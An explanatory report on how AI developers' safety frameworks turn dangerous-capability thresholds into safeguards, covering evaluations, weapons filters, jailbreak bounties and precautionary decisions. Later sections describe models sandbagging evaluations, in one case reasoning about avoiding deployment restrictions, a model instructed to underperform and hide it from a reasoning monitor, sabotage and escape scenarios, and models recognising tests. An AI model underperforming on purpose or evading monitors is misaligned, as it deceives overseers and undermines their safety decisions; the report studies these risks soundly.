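# How AI developers turn a dangerous-capability threshold into working safeguards

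## What a safety framework promises, and the steps from threshold to control

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names dangerous abilities that its models might acquire and commits to protections once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published their own.

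The core of each safety framework is a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will not take some step, usually release, until certain protections exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers models that can give a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards against misuse meet a certain standard, and to keep it under stronger security.

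*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that companies' policies commonly include conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full ability, a timetable for those tests, some form of oversight and a procedure for revising the policy. Most of these commitments are self-imposed. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) addresses newer legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

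### Why capability, and not size or date

A developer could instead tie its protections to a date or to the computing power used in training. Both are easier to determine than a model's abilities, because the developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before the run begins, but has to find out what the model can do.

Developers still choose ability over size, because ability causes the harm and size has become a worse guide to ability. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Its Preparedness Framework therefore also covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from larger ones) if they turn out unexpectedly strong. It also covers some changes that involve no new training, such as publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them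 run the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, adds that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds that laws use.

Another reason to tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities is that safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. Anthropic acknowledges that its weapons filters may occasionally catch legitimate questions. A rule based on size or date would extend such drawbacks to models that pose no such danger.

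This choice creates a measurement problem. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model after it is tested. A model may therefore cross a threshold before anyone can show that it has.

Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed a more general standard for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one of the benchmarks. Perplexity is easier to compare across companies than hacking skill, but it doesn't show whether a model could break into a hospital's network.

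### From threat model to operation

OpenAI's framework describes a process for protecting against dangerous capabilities that can be divided into eight steps: threat model, threshold, evaluation, determination, safeguards, sufficiency test, approval and operation. Every step but the last ends in a document or a decision.

A threat model is an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks a capability most closely only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Threat modeling ends when the Safety Advisory Group,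 made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, approves the threat model. The company then turns the threat model into a threshold, a description of a level of ability. That step ends when the company publishes the threshold in its framework, where outsiders can hold the company to it.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and sets in advance the scores that indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" add evidence that takes more work to gather, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies. The tests should approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI runs them on a version that rarely refuses. The step ends when a Capabilities Report containing the automated results goes to the Safety Advisory Group.

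The group then makes the determination, the formal finding on whether the model has crossed the threshold. It weighs all the available evidence and need not follow the scores. OpenAI lists three outcomes: the model has crossed, it has not, or the group wants a deep dive first. The list has no entry for a model that may have crossed, which is what OpenAI announced about its model Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 did provide for doubt, by letting a model stay under the ordinary protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

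The next step is to specify safeguards. For each way the harm could occur, OpenAI commits to naming a safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works, and the level it must reach. It does this separately for malicious users and for misaligned models, meaning models that take harmful actions on their own. OpenAI puts the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk. It says the report compiles information on the "planned safeguards", so a finished report does not by itself show that any safeguards are in place.

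In the sufficiency test, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's abilities, the evidence on the safeguards, and the danger that other companies' models already pose. The step ends when the group recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes others.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives examples of what to measure when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, such as the time it takes to patch a new jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the protections), but it sets no pass mark for any of them. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is correct about the framework's text,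 but OpenAI sets each pass mark later, in reports that it may redact or summarize before publishing them.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, ends the approval step by making the go or no-go decision, and accepts any remaining risk. Company leadership can also decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse decisions, so it is the only internal check that can overrule the chief executive.

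Outsiders have also questioned the staffing behind safety frameworks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The operation step does not end with a document. OpenAI commits to re-examining a live model's safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

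The steps overlap in practice. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before determining whether it has. The company may also repeat the later steps for the same model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own employees) and another before it reaches outside customers.

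### The four states of a control

Companies use the word "safeguard" for anything from an intention to a running system. A weapons filter, for example, may be only planned or already in use. Anthropic's filter, Constitutional Classifiers, uses separate models to read what users type and what Claude answers, and to block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

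Such a filter is *planned* once the company has decided to have one. It is *built* once it exists and works in tests. Anthropic reported that its pre-launch tests suggested a substantial drop in successful jailbreaks with a moderate amount of extra computing. The filter is *required* when the framework obliges the company to run it for a particular model. It is *in force* when it screens the traffic of actual users and blocks some of it.

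A control can skip one of these stages or reach them out of order. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the filter was built and in force, but the company had not determined that the model's abilities required it. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. A filter could also be required while it is still only planned. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic foresaw that a model might require the stronger safeguards before the company could supply them, and promised to reduce the risk by other means in the meantime.

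People can also disagree about what a framework requires. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High, the lower of its two thresholds, in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability.

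The dispute depends on the layout of a table in OpenAI's framework. The column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, with no condition attached. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. This favours the critics. The framework gives OpenAI some support by allowing a model's lack of autonomy as one possible argument that the risk is low, but that argument is a way to meet the requirement rather than an exemption from it.

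Public announcements often don't distinguish between the four states. In its notice of 7 August 2026 about Astra, OpenAI wrote in a single list that it was implementing stricter security controls, had implemented monitoring, and would work with government agencies on tests. A hurried reader could think all three were already in force.

### Which versions apply, and how the companies compare

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023; version 2 dates from 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 the company announced it would ["evolve" the framework](#) to cover training and deployment together.

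Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite that followed another unreleased OpenAI model's breach of the AI company Hugging Face. The new text does not seem to have appeared. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. The posts under OpenAI's *Safety* heading from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave) but no new Preparedness Framework.

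So version 2 still applies. In it, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the higher threshold, but Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had made that update. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic has changed its structure more. In 2025 it linked each threshold to an AI Safety Level, or ASL, a set of protections for releasing a model and guarding its weights. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for external review, and puts its notes on the ASLs in an appendix. The table uses Anthropic's 2025 rules, because they governed the Opus 4 decision,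 and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Developer | Name of the threshold | What it gates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Release; for cybersecurity, also large-scale internal use. Security controls apply during development | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI | Critical | Development itself, as well as internal use and release | The same |
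| Anthropic (2025 rules) | Capability Threshold, linked to an ASL | Release, and storage of the weights | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Release; for AI research abilities, also large-scale internal use | A company governance body, which reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) |

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta withholds a model it rates as high risk and stops developing one it rates as critical. xAI's August 2025 framework relies more on numerical limits, such as requiring that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

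### High and Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways. The cybersecurity definitions apply that distinction to hacking.

A model is High under the framework if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can meet this threshold by automating either "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", meaning whole attacks on systems with fairly strong defences, or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

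A model can also reach Critical in two ways. The first is to produce working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against "many hardened real-world critical systems", with the help of tools but not of people. Zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is to plan and carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets using "novel strategies", given "only a high level desired goal".

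A High model makes familiar attacks easier to carry out and more numerous, while a Critical one can produce attacks that defenders have not seen. Neither definition contains a number, so the Safety Advisory Group has to decide how well defended a "reasonably hardened" system is and how many systems count as "many". Deciding whether a model has reached either level therefore takes judgement as well as test scores.

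The main decisions under these rules, in order of date, are:

- May 2025, Claude Opus 4: Anthropic activates ASL-3 as a precaution, without finding that the model has crossed the threshold.
- July 2025, ChatGPT agent: OpenAI treats a model as High in biology for the first time, also as a precaution.
- February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex: OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.
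- 7 August 2026, GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability.
- 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra: in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designates the model Critical, its first at that level, and judges the safeguards sufficient for release.
- 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI releases the model, with an account of its protections in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

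## Preparing safeguards before a model reaches the threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, three months after its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The weapons filter that guarded Opus 4 took much longer to make. In August 2024, about nine months before the release, Anthropic was already offering rewards for flaws in its next generation of safeguards (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how outside testers attacked a prototype of the filter on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic also made the released version of the filter block fewer harmless messages than the research version.

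Other safeguards are slow for different reasons. Protecting a model's weights changes how employees work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, and controls on the software that staff can run. Human reviewers need practice on actual cases. Good testers are scarce. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) notes that most expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) may be unable to judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience of breaking a model's defences. OpenAI therefore pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests.

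If a developer waits to build safeguards until it has determined that a model crossed the threshold, it will start late. Anthropic reports that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to establish which side the model is on. Waiting also gives the developer a commercial reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed, because concluding that it has would delay the launch until the safeguards are ready.

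### Anthropic's decision after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from an early snapshot to the final model, and reported the highest score from any version to its decision-makers. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* concludes that the model was far enough below the ASL-3 thresholds for ordinary protections to suffice. But the model had improved in every area tested, and in trials it gave people some help with tasks that stood in for weapons work. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and sped up its work on filters and monitoring.

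After the launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. The company says it wanted to be able to apply the protections before they might be required, and to start early on the several rounds of improvement it expected to need. The decision let Anthropic release Opus 4 without first determining whether the model had crossed the threshold.

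Before that release, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the new filter. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many questions. The programme was invitation-only and ran through HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. Participants attacked the filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that didn't need it. The programme closed on 18 May, and when Opus 4 came out on 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on that model.

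This bounty and other red-teaming exposed a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes for them. Because the filter is separate from the model, tests on an older model can reveal many of the weaknesses the filter will have on a newer one. But a stronger model may give an attacker more useful answers once an attack gets through, and may understand disguised requests that a weaker one would misread. Anthropic tested updated filters itself before launching Opus 4, but the bounty on that model began only after its public release.

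Despite the early start, the filter covered only biological weapons at launch, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was still considering whether to extend the filter to some of these. The company predicted that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

### OpenAI's biology plan of June 2025

OpenAI publicly described its preparations before it released a model that needed them. On 18 June 2025, it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology. Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors to its reasoning model o3 to reach that level. OpenAI gave no exact date.

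The table sorts the main items in the June post by how far OpenAI had got with each.

| Item | What OpenAI described | State on 18 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert threat modelling | Specialists in biosecurity and bioterrorism helped shape the threat model, the capability tests and the usage policies | Built |
| Refusal training | Models refuse openly harmful requests. On research that could serve good or bad ends, they give the public general insight but hold back laboratory detail | In force for openly harmful requests; the cautious default for other research is partly planned |
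| Detection | Monitors on every product that uses a frontier model block unsafe answers and trigger further review | In force |
| Enforcement | AI systems and human reviewers look for misuse. OpenAI can suspend accounts and, in egregious cases, notify the police | In force |
| Red-teaming | Teams of experts try to get past all the defences together | Under way, with no results in the post |
| Security | Access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and a programme against insider threats | In force, to an undisclosed extent |
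| Access for vetted institutions | Rules that would give approved organisations a more helpful model | Planned |

This sorting depends on OpenAI's verbs. The company wrote, for example, that it had "deployed" its monitors but was "developing" its rules for vetted institutions. Refusal training is harder to place because OpenAI wrote that it already followed its published principles on sensitive research, but that its default for the general public "will" err on the side of caution. Red-teaming doesn't fit the categories well either, because it tests safeguards and does not itself stop anyone.

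OpenAI ran early versions of all these measures on many of its current models before the High threshold required them. These models included o3, which OpenAI placed below High. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach. OpenAI says these deployments helped it significantly improve the technical systems and fix problems in how human reviewers handled cases.

The early run gave reviewers good practice, because ordinary traffic contains many legitimate biology questions that a monitor might flag by mistake. It gave weaker evidence about determined attackers, who would have had less to gain from o3 than from a High model. The practice was soon useful because OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology the following month. If the company had started building monitors and training reviewers only in June, it would have had a few weeks to finish.

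### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind uses test results to decide when to speed up preparation. It runs "early warning evaluations" for each of its Critical Capability Levels. Each set of tests has an alert threshold, a result that signals that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. If models improve so fast that the buffer looks too small, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

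When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and what harm it could do, then draws up a response plan. If the model is still some way from the critical level, the plan may consist only of further tests. For a more dangerous model, the plan usually includes stronger security and safeguards against misuse. If the available measures are inadequate, the company may pause release or further development.

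In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the critical level at which a model can help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their cost to a tenth or less. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and that no model reached the critical level in the additional tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the company had deployed safeguards for this risk by 1 August but doesn't describe them.

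Outsiders had to wait for such information. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after a spokesperson first said one was "forthcoming". The spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release.

In biology, the alert threshold gave Google no advance warning. Fifteen experts, eight of them from inside the company, examined how much Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons at greater length, could help an attacker with few resources. They estimated that it would help substantially more than web search with some parts of an attack. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in the same assessment could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. No earlier Gemini model had reached the alert threshold.

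Google launched Deep Think with additional safeguards, including monitoring and the power to disable accounts. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case for these safeguards before launch. The model's security already matched what Google's framework recommended for the critical level, so Google did not have to strengthen it after the alert.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had shown Deep Think to be below the critical level. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold for these weapons. However, the two results are hard to compare because Google had revised its definition of the critical level to focus on the additional harm a model would be expected to cause, a change it says makes the definition better calibrated to the real world. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep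 Think on one set of biology questions but showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

The cybersecurity results show how quickly a buffer can shrink. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard tasks in Google's main hacking benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. On a newer, harder set of 13 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved none from start to finish, and Google judged it to be below the critical level. The next model, in February 2026, was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but again reached only the alert threshold, according to a passage from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents. Google has therefore kept safeguards running for several models in a row without finding that any of them had crossed the critical level.

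In April 2026 Google added another early stage. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that the company later updated, introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. For weapons, the new level differs from the critical one only in referring to "significant" harm instead of "severe" harm. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework doesn't explain the difference. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell how much earlier the company would act under the new level.

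### Rehearsing the evidence for ASL-4

Developers also need time to prepare the argument that their safeguards are good enough. Anthropic practised this in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which examines whether Claude Opus 4 might, on its own initiative, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) expected to need this kind of evidence once a model crossed the company's next threshold for AI research ability, which belongs to ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. It had determined that Opus 4 was below that threshold, so no decision under the policy depended on the report at the time.

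The argument starts from three claims about the model: it is unreliable at long and complex tasks, it can't dependably hide what it is doing, and it probably has no lasting dangerous goals. Each claim has its own evidence. For example, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could complete both an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. When the model reasoned at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task in its reasoning.

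The report then examines nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as the model planting hidden flaws in code or escaping Anthropic's control. For each, it considers whether the model is able and inclined to do it, and whether Anthropic would notice. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic acknowledges that its sabotage tests may not have drawn out the model's full ability.

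Anthropic also tried out a review process. METR and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to challenge such arguments, examined the report. Both could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them to comment on whether the removals were appropriate.

The timing suggests that developers also need to start preparing this kind of evidence early. Anthropic completed the report's main draft on 20 August 2025 and the final version on 26 October. By then it had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report's argument did not cover. Both models had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. If the report had been a condition of release, Anthropic would have needed a new one before launching them.

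In a note on Claude Opus 4.6 the following February, Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that this was becoming harder to say with confidence. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to make an affirmative case, an argument that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Two weeks after the note, version 3.0 of the policy introduced Risk Reports covering all of the company's deployed models.

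### The promise to define ASL-4 in advance

Developers first prepare for a threshold by writing down what it is and what it will require. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-3 and committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had not kept that promise, because its policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4.

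An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated". A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of protections and dropped the requirement that Anthropic define future levels in advance. After Lovely published the article, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The May 2025 policy does have an appendix of detailed thresholds. Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections, which required some account of the ASL-4 thresholds.

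Lovely replied that the original promise had covered more than thresholds. Anthropic had also promised that, before training ASL-3 models, it would define "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4. The policy did not contain these tests in the detail promised. He also objected to how Anthropic had removed the promise. Its main list of policy revisions did not explicitly mention the removal, although a linked document showing the edits did. Anthropic answered that it cannot rewrite the policy at will, because its board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

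A reader of the article suggested another possible defence, that Anthropic may not have "reached" ASL-3 at all because the ASL-3 protections were only a precaution. This reading fits the wording of the promise but would make the promise much less useful, because a developer is most likely to need the next set of rules when it can no longer tell how capable its models are.

On this point, Anthropic complied with the policy that applied in May 2025. It did not do everything it had promised in 2023, and it had dropped the promise seven months before releasing the model that would have tested it. Any commitment to prepare has this weakness, because the developer can usually change the commitment faster than it can do the work.

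### What a plan without a date or pass mark commits a developer to

The only firm condition in OpenAI's June 2025 post comes from the framework, which bars the release of a High model without sufficient safeguards. The post gives no date for having the safeguards ready, but this barely weakens the promise because they must be ready before release. A fixed date could even be worse, since a dangerous model might be ready before it.

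The missing pass mark matters more. If OpenAI's monitors caught 80% of dangerous conversations in a test, an outsider couldn't tell from the post whether that was enough for release. Heidecke said in his Axios interview that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient, and that the company needed something close to perfection. But he did not specify what OpenAI should measure, and a remark in an interview doesn't bind the company the way its framework is supposed to.

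Outsiders could still catch some failures. If OpenAI released a High model with no monitoring, or with nobody to review what the monitors flagged, it would plainly have abandoned the plan. A release with weak monitoring would be much harder to challenge, because the plan commits OpenAI to several kinds of protection but lets the company decide later how well each must work.

Anthropic's decision after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more definite because it had a deadline (the release of the next most advanced model) and a written standard (ASL-3). That standard has no numerical pass mark either: it requires protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. It does break this down into separate requirements, such as red-teaming, monitoring and rapid repair, and Anthropic listed the measures it had taken under each. But the company revealed the decision only when it released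 Opus 4, so outsiders could not have held it to the decision before then. Until that release, it had said publicly that its next model might need ASL-3.

Google DeepMind commits to assessing any model that reaches an alert threshold and forming a response plan, but the plan can range from additional tests to a halt in development. The company also wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do little for society if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. The condition also means that the company could decline to adopt the protocols without failing any of its own tests.

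## Deciding that a model may have crossed the threshold

A developer that is preparing safeguards still has to decide whether a particular model needs them. In biology, it uses indirect evidence to judge how close the model has come to the threshold, because testing the dangerous ability directly would mean helping someone make a weapon.

A developer can conclude that a model has crossed the threshold ("meets" it, in OpenAI's wording), that it has not, or that crossing cannot be ruled out. The Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, separates rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model is below the threshold if it scores low enough on a rule-out test, and has crossed it if it passes a rule-in test. Rule-in tests have higher pass marks and take far more work, because they usually involve human volunteers, so most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out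 tests. A model can therefore score too high for Anthropic to rule out that it has crossed the threshold, without having passed a rule-in test.

Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, this in-between result had the same effect as a positive one, and OpenAI has acted on the same principle several times. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer turns on a threshold's safeguards without finding that the model has crossed it.

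### Proxy tests, experts and trials

Most of the evidence comes from proxy tests, in which the model does a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Proxy tests are easy to repeat, but the developer has to guess what score would be worrying. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model for hours or days and report how much it would help an attacker.

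An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. It comes closest to what the thresholds describe, since most of them concern how much a model helps someone. Such trials were rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

All these methods can make a model look weaker than it is. Refusals are one cause, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers, which can decide the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% cut-off, but 90% with refusals counted as correct.

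A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research found that the model sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, in some cases reasoning explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI later instructed another model, Astra, to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it hides its abilities by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably, which weakens any finding that rests on a low score.

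### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic defined its threshold by how much a model helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, compared with the tools available in 2023. The table lists the main biology tests from the system card.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
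| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Close to human level |

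For the uplift trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

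Opus 4's result was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The margins of error support that caution. The control group's average had a margin of 13 points either way, which put it between 12% and 38%. With the Opus 4 group's score held at 63%, the uplift would be about 5.3 at the low end of that range and about 1.7 at the high end. Both of Anthropic's limits fall between those two figures.

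The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range of about 1.1 to 3.5, which also extends past 2.8, so the trial alone can't explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. The virology tasks separated them more clearly, because Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one of the two tasks and Sonnet 4 on neither. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who tested both models over three days, reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon. They found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already placed below the threshold. Anthropic also says some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

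Other tests were of little use for the decision. Both models matched or beat experts on 17 of the weapons questions, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. On the virology questions with images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored above the experts' average.

The finding on Sonnet 4 was less certain than its label suggests. The model scored between the two marks on both virology tasks, and Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation of scores in that range. Its uplift figure also came from an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the result, and released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 protections.

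Anthropic also had to rule out the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4. That level concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. An expert who spent two days assessing this found that Opus 4 was no real advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both Claude 4 models fell clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic therefore ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4, though it remained unsure whether the model had crossed the lower threshold.

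Anthropic's own tests for weapons risks covered only biology. It drew on work by British and American government institutes for chemical risks. A US nuclear agency tested the model for radiological and nuclear risks and shared only high-level results.

### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

Two months later OpenAI also made a precautionary finding in biology, for a different reason. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run code, but its test results were mostly close to those of o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It had the best score on correcting laboratory procedures, but that score was below the median expert's 42%.

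The agent had a clearer advantage on questions that depended on finding obscure publications. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave it ten very hard questions of this kind. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, and thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. However, OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, and the experts found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

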